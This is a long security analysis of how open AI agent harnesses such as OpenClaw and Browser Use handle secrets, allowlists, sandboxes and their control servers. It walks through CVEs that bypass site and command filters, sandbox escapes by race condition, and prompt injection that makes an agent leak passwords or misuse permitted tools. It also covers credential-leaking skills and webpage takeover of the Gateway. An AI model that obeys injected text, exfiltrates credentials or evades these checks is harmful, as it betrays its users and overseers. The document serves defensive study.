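OpenClaw can run commands on the user's machine, so secrets stored in files are a greater concern than they are for an agent confined to web pages. An older version of its documentation names several files that could hold credentials in plain text, including the main settings file and the file of login profiles. Users could instead keep a secret elsewhere, such as in a password manager, and put only a reference to it in the settings. OpenClaw would then look up the secret at startup and keep it in memory. But users had to opt in for each credential, and the documentation noted that "Plaintext still works."

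OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* also warns that references help only if no old plain-text copies remain, because an agent can use its file or command tools to read any plain-text credential it can reach, even when the harness hides that credential everywhere else. OpenClaw therefore tells people who run it in production to remove the old copies, check with an audit command that none remain, and isolate any credential that can't use a reference. The older edition adds that backups and copied settings files need the same care.

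This warning is useful, but it leaves a lot of work to the user. If someone moves a key into a password manager but forgets an old backup that contains it, a hijacked agent can still read the key.

### Three leaks in early 2026

Three flaws that OpenClaw fixed in February and March 2026 involved secrets that were outside their intended location. None required a malicious web page.

A web address can include a username and password before the site's name, and some OpenClaw users had credentials in the addresses of their messaging channels. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-35644* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, OpenClaw included these addresses in snapshots of the Gateway's settings and channel status, so anyone with read-only access to the Gateway could collect the credentials. Version 2026.3.22 fixed the flaw, which scored 7.1 on version 4 of the CVSS severity scale and 6.5 on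 version 3.1.

CVE-2026-32897 could expose the access token that lets a program connect to the Gateway, OpenClaw's central server. OpenClaw can include the owner's ID in the system prompt, and an optional setting replaces the ID with a hash, a scrambled value computed from the ID and a secret key. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-32897* (2026), if the user turned on this setting without supplying a key, OpenClaw used the access token as the key. It then sent the hash to the model's provider with every prompt, and someone who obtained the prompts could derive the token from the hash.

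The entry doesn't explain how, but the obvious method is to guess a token, compute the hash for the owner's ID, and compare it with the one in the prompt. This could work against a short token the user made up, but not realistically against a long random one, which may be why the scores are low. VulnCheck, the company that assigned the CVE, gave it 3.7 on version 3.1 of the scale, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 5.3. Version 2026.2.22 fixed it.

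The other flaw, CVE-2026-27003, put tokens into logs. Snyk's *Insufficiently Protected Credentials Affecting openclaw package* (2026) lists crash reports and support bundles among the places an attacker might find them, and gives 2026.2.15 as the fixed version. A user who sent the developers a log when asking for help could have sent a working token with it.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the first two flaws when it assessed them in March and April 2026. The GCVE entries link to the project's advisories and to the code changes that fixed each flaw, so anyone can check what went wrong. A closed harness could contain similar mistakes, but outsiders would have a much harder time finding a token hidden in a hash there.

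### The secret store in OpenClaw 2.0

Version 2.0 changed how users hand over a secret. According to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, the agent can now request a credential by name and give a reason. The user types it into a masked box, and the Gateway saves it directly to a store, keeping it out of the chat, transcript and prompt. TechSpot also reports an optional connection to the password manager 1Password.

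The store holds protected secrets and agent-readable values. Once a protected secret is saved, nobody can read it back through the Gateway, and the harness uses it only where the settings refer to it or through the proxy described below. The harness gives agent-readable values as plain text to commands that the agent runs on the Gateway's machine, and OpenClaw states that the agent can print, send or save them. A hijacked agent could do the same, so making a password agent-readable gives up most of the benefit of the store.

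OpenClaw has an optional proxy for commands that need a protected secret, for example to call an online service. The proxy is a program that sits between the command and the internet. The command receives encrypted text in place of the secret and sends its request through the proxy. If the destination is on the exact list of sites the user has approved for that secret, the proxy swaps in the real value and forwards the request; otherwise, it refuses the request.

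This is much stronger than the 2025 version of Browser Use's scheme, because a hijacked agent that sends the stand-in to the attacker's site gets nothing. Even if the command avoids the proxy, the attacker receives only the encrypted text. Still, the proxy is off by default, and it has limits when it is on:

- It covers commands that run on the Gateway's machine, so it doesn't protect a password that the agent types into a web page.
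- It can't stop an approved site from repeating the secret in its reply, which would put the real value back within the agent's reach.
- It doesn't restrict what the agent does at the approved site. An agent with a protected key to a file-storage service could still follow an injection and delete the user's files.

Hermes, another agent project, also has an optional proxy of this kind. In a comparison with Hermes, OpenClaw acknowledges that neither project's proxy replaces isolating the agent's processes and network.

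### Is the store encrypted?

The store reportedly keeps secrets on disk without encryption. The source is ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register, which is weaker evidence than the project's own documentation would be. If the report is true, the rule that nobody can read a protected secret back applies only to requests made through the Gateway. Someone who copied the store's file from a stolen laptop or a backup could read the secrets, unless the whole disk or backup was encrypted. An agent whose commands had permission to open the file could also read them.

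Encrypting the file would help if someone stole a backup, but it would help less against a hijacked agent. The Gateway has to start without a person present, so it needs the decryption key somewhere on the machine, and an agent with the same permissions as the Gateway might find it. Keeping the agent away from the file and the key would require a separate user account, a sandbox or an outside secret manager.

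OpenClaw 2.0's setup first scans the machine for AI access the user already has, including API keys and sign-ins for Codex, ChatGPT and Claude. It then tests the selected one with a real request before saving it, according to Help Net Security. The scan saves the user some typing, but a hijacked agent with similar access to the machine could run the same search.

### How often skills leak credentials

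A skill can undo this protection by printing a secret that the harness kept out of the prompt. The largest study of this problem, *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the BrowseSafe++ team), sampled skills from SkillsMP as it stood on February 12, 2026. SkillsMP is a separate marketplace from OpenClaw's ClawHub.

The team first searched each skill's description and code for words and patterns linked to credentials. They then checked whether the description mentioned sending or storing a credential, and whether the code passed one to a function that writes logs, saves files or uses the network. They ran the remaining skills in a sandbox with fake credentials, and three reviewers classified the results.

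| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| All skills on the marketplace | 170,226 |
| Random sample | 17,022 |
| Contained credential-related words or patterns | 8,679 |
| Still suspicious after analysis of text and code | 3,156 |
| Flagged when run in the sandbox | 1,427 |
| Confirmed by the reviewers | 520 |

The 520 confirmed skills make up 3.1% of the sample and contained 1,708 separate issues. The reviewers judged 83 of the skills malicious and attributed the other 437 to careless developers. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the first search would have missed any skill that handled credentials without using any of the expected words. A user who installed ten skills at random would have about a 27% chance of getting at least one affected skill, but people don't choose skills at random, and the popular ones could be better or worse than average.

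Most of the careless leaks came from debugging output, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues that the team classed as vulnerabilities. Developers often have a program print its data while they look for a bug. In an ordinary program, only the person at the screen reads that output, but an agent's harness captures it and adds it to the prompt. A skill that prints an API key therefore sends the key to the model's provider and puts it where an attacker can extract it through prompt injection.

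Another 107 skills had a real credential written into their published files, where anyone could copy it. Chen and colleagues report that developers fixed 91.6% of these cases after being told, but copies of the projects still contained credentials that had been removed from the originals. Deleting a credential doesn't disable it, so the developer also has to cancel it with the service that issued it.

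In the sandbox, the researchers could exploit the leaks in 466 of the 520 skills. This doesn't mean that attackers had done so in practice, and the study doesn't compare open harnesses with closed ones. The printing problem could affect both, since Claude and ChatGPT also support skills. The risk depends on whether a harness removes secrets from a program's output before adding that output to the prompt, which anyone can check in an open harness.

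### How closed agents handle logins

Mudryi and colleagues expected closed agents to share Browser Use's flaws because many follow a similar design, but this was a guess because they couldn't see the closed agents' code. At least one closed agent handled passwords differently.

OpenAI's Operator, launched in January 2025, used a browser on OpenAI's servers. When it reached a login form, it asked the user to take control, type the password and return control. OpenAI said at launch that Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user typed while in control. The 2025 proof of concept would not have worked against Operator in the same way, because an agent that never holds a password or a placeholder can't be tricked into filling one in on the wrong site.

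The handover protected only the password. After the login, Operator continued in the user's session, where an injection on a later page could still have made it take unwanted actions. It therefore also needed protection against injections, and Mudryi and colleagues mention one such measure, a separate model that monitored for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task. The user also had to be present at each login, so the handover is poorly suited to unattended tasks such as paying bills overnight.

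Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas work in a browser on the user's own computer, where the user may already be logged in to email, a bank and other accounts. The agent can use these accounts without a password, but a prompt injection on one site may be able to make it act in any of the others. At its launch, Atlas included a logged-out mode that keeps the agent away from existing sessions. In this mode, the agent could compare electricity tariffs but couldn't pay a bill that requires the user to be logged in.

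None of these approaches depends on closed code. A Browser Use user can log in by hand in a browser reserved for the agent, stay logged out of everything else there, and give the harness no passwords. The electricity account would still be at risk from an injection, but the bank and email accounts would not be open in that browser. The cookies would stay on the user's machine, whereas Operator's were on OpenAI's servers.

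Users of a closed agent mostly have to trust what the vendor says about how it treats their secrets. Operator users could see the login form and take control of it, but could not check that OpenAI's servers had stopped recording. With Browser Use, reviewers can read the code that replaces placeholders with real secrets, which is how Mudryi and colleagues found that it did so regardless of the site.

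## How agents limit what their tools may do

A list of permitted sites should keep Browser Use away from pages like the one where Mudryi and colleagues collected the fake password. OpenClaw can also limit which commands its agent runs, and it can confine the agent's tools to a sandbox so a harmful command reaches only part of the machine. Ordinary code outside the model enforces these limits, so they still apply after an injection takes over the model, as long as that code works.

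| Limit | What the software checks | When | Which component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites (Browser Use) | The site's name, against the user's list | Before the browser opens an address | The part of the harness that controls the browser |
| Commands (OpenClaw) | The command's text, against an allowlist and earlier approvals | Before each command runs | A process on the user's machine that runs commands for the Gateway |
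| Sandbox (OpenClaw with Docker) | Settings for shared folders, network access and security profiles | When the harness creates the sandbox | The harness checks the settings; Docker and the operating system enforce them |

### Sites: how CVE-2025-47241 worked

A Browser Use user lists the permitted sites when setting up the agent. In version 0.1.44, the harness checked an address against this list before the browser opened it, according to the project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-X39X-9QW5-GHRF* (2025). The harness refused any address that didn't match or that caused an error in the check.

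The flaw was in how the harness found the site's name. When an address includes login details, they come before that name, with a colon between the username and password and an @ sign after them. Suppose the list contains only `power.example`, and an injection persuades the model to open an address whose main part is `power.example:x@thief.example`. Version 0.1.44 handled it like this:

1. The harness extracted the whole main part, including the false login details.
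2. It then tried to remove the port number, which can follow a site's name after a colon. To do so it cut the text at the first colon and kept what came before, which was `power.example`.
3. This matched the list, so the harness approved the address.
4. The browser received the original address, treated everything before the @ sign as login details, and connected to `thief.example`.

The same mistake could block a legitimate address. If someone put real login details in front of `power.example`, the cut would leave only their username, which wasn't on the list.

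A correct check discards everything up to the @ sign before it removes the port number. Browser Use is written in Python, which has a standard function that does both and returns only the site's name. In version 0.1.45, Browser Use (2025) changed the check to use only this name and added tests for four disguised addresses. The old check would have let only one of the four through, because it cut addresses at a plain colon and the others have none. Later versions moved the check into a component named SecurityWatchdog, and a copy of the code on Glama includes a test for the bypass.

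The reviewers' demonstration address actually led to a service on the user's machine. Programs often accept requests from the same machine that they would refuse from the internet, so an attacker could use the agent to reach services they couldn't reach directly.

Even when the check works correctly, users need to know which sites each entry on the list covers. In Browser Use 0.1.44, `power.example` also permitted every site whose name ended in `.power.example`. According to the documentation for Browser Use's hosted service, the same entry there covers only that exact name over an encrypted connection, and users must add an asterisk to include the other sites. The narrower meaning is safer if a company lets strangers publish pages under its own domain name, as some hosting companies do.

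The check can also run outside the harness. Browserbase, which provides hosted browsers for agents, attaches the list to the browser session and stops forbidden pages from loading, so the harness doesn't have to predict where the browser will go. The customer has to trust the service but can test it with disguised addresses like the four above.

### Why one flaw has scores of 9.3 and 4.0

Mudryi and colleagues rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025) lists the same score for the project's advisory. The official record in the US National Vulnerability Database lists a medium score of 4.0. That score came from MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE system, according to CIRCL's copy of the record, *FKIE_CVE-2025-47241* (2025), which shows the database's own analysis as "Deferred".

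Both scores use CVSS 3.1 and are for an attack made over the network without an account. The advisory rates the attack as easy and the loss of confidential information as high. But MITRE rates the attack as difficult, with no loss of confidential information and only a small loss of integrity (unauthorised changes).

The disagreement about damage affects the score more. Under the CVSS formula, adopting only MITRE's rating of the damage would lower the score from 9.3 to 5.8, while adopting only its rating of the difficulty would lower it to 7.5.

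By itself, the bypass only lets the agent open a page that the user had forbidden. To steal a password this way, an attacker also needs a successful injection and an agent that holds a password. MITRE's lower score makes sense for the flaw in isolation, and the higher one for someone who had given Browser Use a password and relied on the list to keep it from other sites, since the project had no other defence of this kind. A company that only patches flaws rated 7 or above would have patched this one under the higher score but not under the lower one.

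### Commands: OpenClaw's filter

OpenClaw's commands are harder to check than an address. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, OpenClaw compares the command's text with an allowlist, checks whether the user has approved the command before, and then runs it. If the user chooses to always allow a program, OpenClaw saves the program's file path. Outside a sandbox, an approved command runs with full access to the machine's files and programs.

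Of the 470 advisories they collected, 77 (16.4%) concern this filter. In their February count, its share was 24.2%, the largest of any component. Many of these flaws come from the assumption that software can tell what a command will do by reading its text. Three bypasses that OpenClaw patched between February 22 and 24 show different ways this assumption can fail.

One flaw in OpenClaw's filter involved line breaks. The shell, the program that interprets commands, lets people split a long command across two lines and joins the pieces before running it. It also lets one command contain another. The filter did not treat the line break as the shell does, so it could miss a nested command that the shell then ran.

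Another involved BusyBox, a single program that contains many standard tools, including a shell. The word after the program's name selects the tool. If a user permanently approved a harmless command that ran through BusyBox's shell, OpenClaw saved the location of BusyBox, so later commands through the same shell needed no approval. For several other programs whose purpose is to start something else, the filter already checked what they started, but it didn't do this for BusyBox.

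The last arose because many standard tools accept a shortened option name if only one option matches. OpenClaw allowed a text-sorting tool but banned one of its options. OpenClaw checked only for the option's full name, so a shortened version got through and the tool treated it as the banned option.

The shell joins the lines, BusyBox picks the tool, and the sorting program expands the option, so OpenClaw's filter would have caught only the nested command even with an exact copy of the shell's parser. To tell what a command does from its text, a developer has to reproduce the behaviour of the shell and of every program on the allowlist.

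After OpenClaw's fixes, the filter rejects commands with that kind of line break, looks inside BusyBox commands, and expands shortened options before checking them. It also rejects options that are unknown or ambiguous.

Suwansathit and colleagues also suggest running allowlisted programs without a shell, by passing the program's name and its arguments separately. This would solve the problem with nested commands, because there would be no shell to run them. It wouldn't solve the other two problems, since BusyBox would still select a tool and the sorting program would still accept a shortened option. It would also rule out commands that feed one program's output into another, unless the harness connected the programs itself.

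Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) describes a similar gap, CVE-2026-44115, which came to light in April. It involves a shell feature for passing a block of text to a program. Unless the block is marked as literal, the shell replaces variable names in it with their values, which on many machines include API keys. OpenClaw checked the command before the shell filled in the keys, so the command looked safe. Cyera gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8.

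### The sandbox: what OpenClaw asked Docker to do

A sandbox should limit the damage when a command gets past the filter. OpenClaw can run tools in a container, which gives a program its own restricted view of files and the network. Docker creates the container, and the operating system keeps the program inside it.

A container needs some access to the rest of the machine to be useful. For example, an agent can't sort a folder of invoices unless the container shares that folder with the machine. The harness's settings specify this access, and before a fix in February 2026, OpenClaw passed those settings to Docker without checking them.

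One setting could give the container access to the Docker socket, which programs use to send Docker commands. An agent could then start a second container with access to the whole disk, bypassing the first container's isolation. Other settings could give the container the machine's own network access or turn off the operating system's extra restrictions. An attacker had to influence the settings to exploit this, for example through a malicious plugin or an agent session that could write to OpenClaw's configuration.

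The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude from this that OpenClaw had relied on Docker's default settings for isolation and had enforced nothing itself. The new code blocks sharing of certain system folders, Docker's own connection, and any folder that contains them. It resolves each path to its actual location before checking it against the list of blocked paths.

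The published list of blocked folders does not include those where people normally keep their documents. OpenClaw could hardly block these outright, because users share them with the agent on purpose. But a container can pass every check and still give a hijacked agent access to a folder of bank statements, so the user has to decide what to share.

Suwansathit and colleagues count 39 advisories about the container boundary and rate two as critical and 14 as high. One that doesn't involve settings describes a sandbox with a remote desktop that had no password, so anyone who could reach it over the network could see and control the sandbox. These advisories matter only if the sandbox is on, and a later section covers which agents turn one on by default.

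### CVE-2026-44112: changing a file after the check

Cyera, a data-security company, found a different problem in OpenShell, another sandbox that OpenClaw can use. OpenShell lets the agent write only within a permitted folder. It checks that the file's path leads inside the folder, then writes to that path.

An attacker who already controls a program in the sandbox can use the short interval between the check and the write. During the check, the path leads to an ordinary file in the permitted folder. The program then redirects the path, for example by putting a symbolic link there, which is a file that points to another location. The write follows the link and lands outside the sandbox. If the timing is wrong, the program can try again.

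Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, a type of race condition. The usual fix is to open the file once, confirm that the open file is inside the permitted folder, and write to that same open file. A later change to the path then has no effect.

Cyera disclosed the flaw with three others, including CVE-2026-44115:

| Flaw | What it allowed | Cyera's score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | Writing files outside the sandbox | 9.6 |
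| CVE-2026-44115 | Reading keys through a command that looked safe | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-44118 | Gaining the owner's powers over OpenClaw | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-44113 | Reading files outside the sandbox | 7.7 |

CVE-2026-44113 is the same race condition, but with a read instead of a write. CVE-2026-44118 was a simpler mistake. A program on the same machine with a valid access token could identify itself as acting for the owner, and OpenClaw didn't check this against the login.

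Cyera explains how an attacker could combine the flaws. A prompt injection or malicious plugin first runs code in the sandbox. The attacker then reads files and keys, gains the owner's privileges, and writes a backdoor outside the sandbox to keep access. The later steps depend on the first, but a sandbox is meant to contain an agent after that kind of failure.

The severity of the race condition is also open to dispute. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) lists a score of 6.3 (medium) for CVE-2026-44112 alongside Cyera's 9.6 (critical). Cyera sells products for this kind of risk, so it has some reason to prefer the higher score. OpenClaw fixed all four flaws in version 2026.4.22, according to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*. That release came about a week after Suwansathit and colleagues finished their count, so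 their 470 advisories probably don't include these flaws.

### When the check and the action disagree

Most of these flaws have the same cause. One piece of software approves an input, another acts on it, and the attacker finds an input that the two treat differently.

| Flaw | What the check found | What the software then did |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-47241 | A permitted site before the first colon | The browser connected to the site after the @ sign |
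| Line break | No nested command | The shell joined the lines and ran one |
| BusyBox | A program the user had approved | BusyBox started a shell that could run other commands |
| Shortened option | A spelling that wasn't banned | The sorting tool treated it as the banned option |
| CVE-2026-44115 | A harmless block of text | The shell inserted secret values into it |
| CVE-2026-44112 | A path inside the permitted folder | The write followed a changed path out of the folder |

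The last row differs slightly because the check was correct when it ran and the file changed afterwards. Some flaws don't fit this pattern. OpenClaw had no check on its container settings that could have disagreed with Docker, and in CVE-2026-44118 it accepted what the connecting program sent without verifying it.

The same disagreement turns up elsewhere in OpenClaw. Suwansathit and colleagues counted seven advisories in February in which an attacker could get around a block on internal network addresses. Such an address can be written in more than one way, and the block missed some of them. Another eight advisories involved file paths, including cases where OpenClaw checked a path before working out where its links led.

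Developers can avoid many of these flaws by acting on the result of the check instead of the original input. A harness could split an address into its parts, check the site's name, and build a new address for the browser from the checked parts. The browser then never receives the attacker's version, so it can't parse it differently than the harness did. This is much harder with shell commands, where the only practical choice may be to refuse anything unusual, including some harmless commands.

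Reports from users, a separate source from the advisories, also suggest that the problem goes beyond a few isolated bugs. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. They concluded that the weaknesses were recurring failures at the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of the system. They did not confirm that attackers could exploit every weakness, and their category is broader than a mismatch between what is checked and what is done.

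All of this applies whether or not the code is public. A closed agent also has to check addresses before a browser opens them, and a later section describes the same kind of flaw in a proprietary assistant.

### When the agent misuses a permitted tool

Suppose all these checks work. The bill-paying agent can visit only the electricity company's site, can't run commands, and works in a sandbox. The invoice page contains an injected instruction to change the bank account that receives refunds. The agent opens a permitted site, clicks a link, types a number and presses "Save". The site list doesn't block this, because the user wanted the agent to use that site.

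Suwansathit and colleagues make the same point about OpenClaw's command filter, which receives what looks like a legitimate request from the agent and has no information about why the model made it. Mudryi and colleagues list "tool misuse" as a high-severity risk for browsing agents. In their example, a model uses its permitted typing tool to enter a harmful script into a web application instead of a search query.

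Limiting what tools may do is especially difficult for browsing agents because their tools are so general. If a tool were called "pay this supplier, up to €100", the harness could identify the action and check the amount. But the effect of "click element 39" depends on the page, so the harness would have to interpret the page to determine whether the button pays a bill or closes the account.

Some evidence suggests that attacks can still succeed after developers harden an agent's software. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with extra defences. They planted marked credentials in each test environment and checked whether these appeared where they shouldn't, such as in the agent's replies, outgoing messages or logs. Between 20%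 and 70% of attacks succeeded across the three platforms and five models.

With GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 70% to 22% under SeClaw's defences. Part of the drop came from removing features attackers could use, including the loader for plugins that come with skills. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was already close to 22% on every platform, and the extra defences made almost no difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on SeClaw in two of the four attack categories, including prompt injection.

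The tasks behind these figures included malicious add-ons and tampering with the agent's memory, as well as misuse of permitted tools. All five models now have successors. Even so, 22% of 406 tasks is about 89 successful attacks on a platform built for security. Niu and colleagues attribute some of the remaining risk to missing limits within the agent. Skills and plugins receive all of the agent's permissions when it loads them, and outgoing requests share one set of credentials regardless of what prompted them.

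Filters are still worth having because a correct list of allowed sites restricts the attacker to what the electricity company's site permits. The attacker may still be able to change the refund account, but can't open the user's email.

To limit tools further, a harness has to consider where instructions and data came from as well as which tool the model wants to use. Mudryi and colleagues describe systems in which developers write rules about this, such as a ban on sending private data from a document to an outside address. Software outside the model checks every action against the rules before the agent carries it out. Suwansathit and colleagues propose labelling all text in the prompt with its origin, so that a request from a web page could have fewer permissions than one from the user.

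Ordinary tasks mix trusted and untrusted information, which is a problem for both proposals. To pay the electricity bill, the agent has to use an amount from a web page. A rule that blocks payments based on web content would also block this task, so the developer needs a narrower rule, perhaps one that accepts the amount from the page but takes the recipient only from the user. Someone has to write such a rule for each kind of action that could do harm, and the harness has to recognise the action when it receives only a click.

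Mudryi and colleagues also describe a design that splits the agent in two. One part plans the task and never receives raw untrusted text, while the other reads pages and carries out the plan. They cite tests in which this reduced successful injections to zero without affecting normal use. The design suits tasks whose steps can be planned in advance, such as paying a known supplier. It is harder to apply when the next step depends on the content of a page, as it often does in browsing.

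## Risks of running the agent yourself: control servers, message channels and add-ons

Whoever controls the Gateway, OpenClaw's central server, can switch off the agent's command filter and sandbox, because both are settings. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop is therefore also running a server, and has to keep strangers from sending it commands. About half of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues collected concern this problem. They attribute 121 to connections with the Gateway and 119 to the adapters that receive chat messages. Another 28 involve plugins and skills, and only 11 involve the text that reaches the model.

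### What each part accepts, and why

The Gateway stores the settings and conversations. It also passes commands to nodes, which are companion apps on the user's phone, Mac or other machines. A node may be able to run commands, take screenshots or read contacts. The user can control all of this from a web dashboard. Any program that connects to the Gateway must present either a token (a long random string) or a password the user chose.

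By default, the Gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) attributes this default to the assumption that local access is safe. The command-line tool, the Mac app and the dashboard all connect locally, so OpenClaw's developers relaxed several checks for local connections.

The adapters connect the Gateway to 15 messaging services, including Telegram, Slack and WhatsApp. Each adapter has an allowlist because strangers can often message the same account, but the adapter relies on the service to identify the sender.

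Skills come from ClawHub (OpenClaw's public registry) or a folder on the user's machine. When a session starts, the harness copies each skill's instruction file into the prompt, where it has the same standing as instructions from the operator (the person who runs the agent). This design assumes that the operator chose the skill and wants everything in it.

OpenClaw still treats logged-in operators and installed plugins as trusted unless they cross a separate boundary, such as the sandbox, according to a July 2026 advisory in GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026). A plugin that abuses only the access every plugin gets would therefore not count as a flaw in OpenClaw, so advisory totals probably leave out most malicious add-ons.

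### CVE-2026-25253: a link that gave away the token

The security company depthfirst found the first takeover with software that traces how data moves through a program's code. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes three things the dashboard did, each in a different file:

1. It accepted a Gateway address from the link that opened it, and saved that address.
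2. It connected to the address as soon as the page loaded.
3. It sent the user's stored token while connecting.

Each of these is reasonable alone, since a user might have a Gateway on another machine. Together, they let anyone who got the user to open an altered link have the token sent to an address of their choice.

A stolen token alone would not have been enough against most users, because their Gateways accept only local connections. The researcher at depthfirst got around this by running the rest of the attack inside the victim's own browser. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading data from another, but they don't apply this rule to WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so both sides can send messages at any time. The server therefore has to check which site a WebSocket request came from, and the Gateway didn't do this.

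The malicious page opened the dashboard in a background window with the altered address, which sent the token to the attacker. The page then connected from the victim's browser to the Gateway on the same machine. The token carried administrator rights, so the page could turn off the approval prompts, set commands to run outside the sandbox, and then run one. The attack required no flaw in the sandbox. It also didn't involve the language model, so a model that resisted prompt injection would not have helped.

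According to the project's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the flaw has a severity rating of 8.8 and affected any installation whose user had logged in to the dashboard. Version 2026.1.29 fixed it by requiring the user's confirmation before the dashboard connects to a new address.

Other parts of OpenClaw had the same weakness. OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026) reports that a tool the agent used to contact the Gateway accepted an address without enough restrictions. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that the connection sent the token, so an injection that supplied the address could have stolen it. In a third case, described in the July advisory, a message feature could send Gateway credentials to an address the model supplied, but only if that address was on the same machine. Browser Use had a similar flaw, since it typed passwords into any site the model had opened.

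### ClawJacked: guessing the password from a web page

Oasis Security disclosed the second takeover on February 26, 2026. By then the Gateway did check where some WebSocket connections came from, but only for the dashboard and the embedded chat window. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, describes how a web page could still take over:

1. The user opens a malicious page in an ordinary browser.
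2. A script on the page connects to the Gateway and identifies itself as the command-line tool. That tool doesn't normally run in a browser, so the Gateway skips the check on which site the connection came from.
3. The script guesses passwords. The Gateway normally allowed ten attempts a minute and then locked the client out for five minutes, but it exempted connections from the same machine, which is where the browser runs.
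4. After a correct guess, the script registers as a new device. The user would normally have to approve this, but the Gateway approved local devices automatically.
5. The script can now talk to the agent, read old conversations, change settings and send commands to the nodes.

In Oasis Security's tests, the script made more than 300 guesses a second, enough to try a list of 10,000 passwords in about 30 seconds. With the normal limit, the same list would have taken about three and a half days, and the user would have had to keep the page open the whole time. Neither speed would have been enough to guess a long random token.

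In early 2026, Chrome and Edge let a secure web page open such a connection without asking the user, while Safari blocked it. Firefox had begun to ask for permission, but by default only for people who used its strict tracking protection.

Particle News lists credentials among the things an attacker could then copy, but Luz notes that the Gateway hides secret values when it returns its settings. This would have slowed an attacker only a little, because they could tell the agent to search the user's messages for keys, or run a command on one of the nodes.

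### Which version fixed it, and which CVE it has

OpenClaw's advisories contradict two published claims about the ClawJacked flaw. Particle News reports that version 2026.2.26 fixed it, and Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Agents* identifies it as CVE-2026-25253.

The relevant advisory, OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), lists 2026.2.25 as the fixed version. It does not use the name ClawJacked, but it describes the same three weaknesses and credits a reporter called "luz-oasis". The wrong version number may come from the release date, since The Hacker News (2026) reports that 2026.2.25 came out on February 26. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) links this advisory to that CVE, and another GitLab entry links the dashboard flaw to CVE-2026-25253.

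| | Dashboard flaw | ClawJacked |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2026-25253 | CVE-2026-32025 |
| First fixed version | 2026.1.29 | 2026.2.25 |
| What the attack needed, besides a visit to a malicious page or link | A user who had logged in to the dashboard | A password that the attacker could guess |
| Score on CVSS 3.1 | 8.8 | 7.5 |

Because of the mix-up, someone who had installed 2026.1.29 and then read that ClawJacked was CVE-2026-25253 could have wrongly concluded that they already had the fix. Reporters had no official record to check at first, because the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2026-32025* (2026), appeared on March 19, three weeks after the disclosure.

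Sources also differ on the flaw's severity. Oasis Security reports that OpenClaw's team rated it high, but the published advisory labels it moderate and stresses that the attacker has to guess the password. That condition protects people with strong passwords, but 30 seconds on a malicious page could have been long enough for an attacker to guess a common one.

Version 2026.2.25 checks the origin of all direct browser connections, limits password guesses over them even from the same machine, and, except for the dashboard, no longer silently approves them as devices. However, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026), attackers could still get around the limit on guesses with fake device tokens until version 2026.3.31.

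### Allowlists that matched changeable names

An attacker who gets past a message adapter's allowlist doesn't need prompt injection, because the agent treats their message as an instruction from an authorised person. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories in which attackers could bypass the allowlist because OpenClaw identified senders by names that senders could change.

Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations can host themselves, gives each account a permanent ID and a display name that its owner can edit. OpenClaw checked senders against the operator's list of allowed users and accepted a match on either. If the operator had allowed "alice", anyone on the same service could rename themselves "alice" and instruct the agent. The fix removed the display name check.

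Telegram identifies each account by a permanent number, but many people also have a username, which is easier to put on an allowlist. If the owner gives up a username, someone else can claim it. An agent whose operator allowed a friend's username might then take commands from a stranger, even though the operator hasn't changed any settings.

OpenClaw's developers had intended usernames to work. They had even written an automated test to confirm that a message from a listed username got through, and it passed. The fix reversed the test, which now confirms that OpenClaw blocks such a message. Since the change would have locked out legitimate users, the developers also added a repair tool that asks Telegram for the number behind each listed username. (If a username had already changed hands, the tool would presumably save the new owner's number.)

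The same error appeared in the adapters for Google Chat, Feishu, Discord, Matrix and iMessage, among others. Different developers wrote the adapters separately, with no shared code for identifying a sender, and each chose the readable name over the permanent ID. Suwansathit and colleagues blame this separate development for the error and argue that one shared function would have prevented all 13 flaws. This seems right for the flaws involving names, though someone would still have had to specify the permanent field for each service.

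Ten more advisories involved adapters that did not properly verify that a message came from the messaging service. For Twilio, a telephone and text-message service, the documentation described skipping this check as a "less secure" option. A correct allowlist does little to prevent these attacks, because the attacker can forge the sender's permanent ID along with the message.

### How a malicious skill gets the operator's trust

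A skill called "yahoofinance" appeared on ClawHub as a tool for looking up share prices, but it contained no finance functions. Its instruction file listed a supposedly required helper program, whose name made it look like part of OpenClaw. Windows users were instructed to download and run the helper, and Mac users to open a web page and paste a command from it into their terminal.

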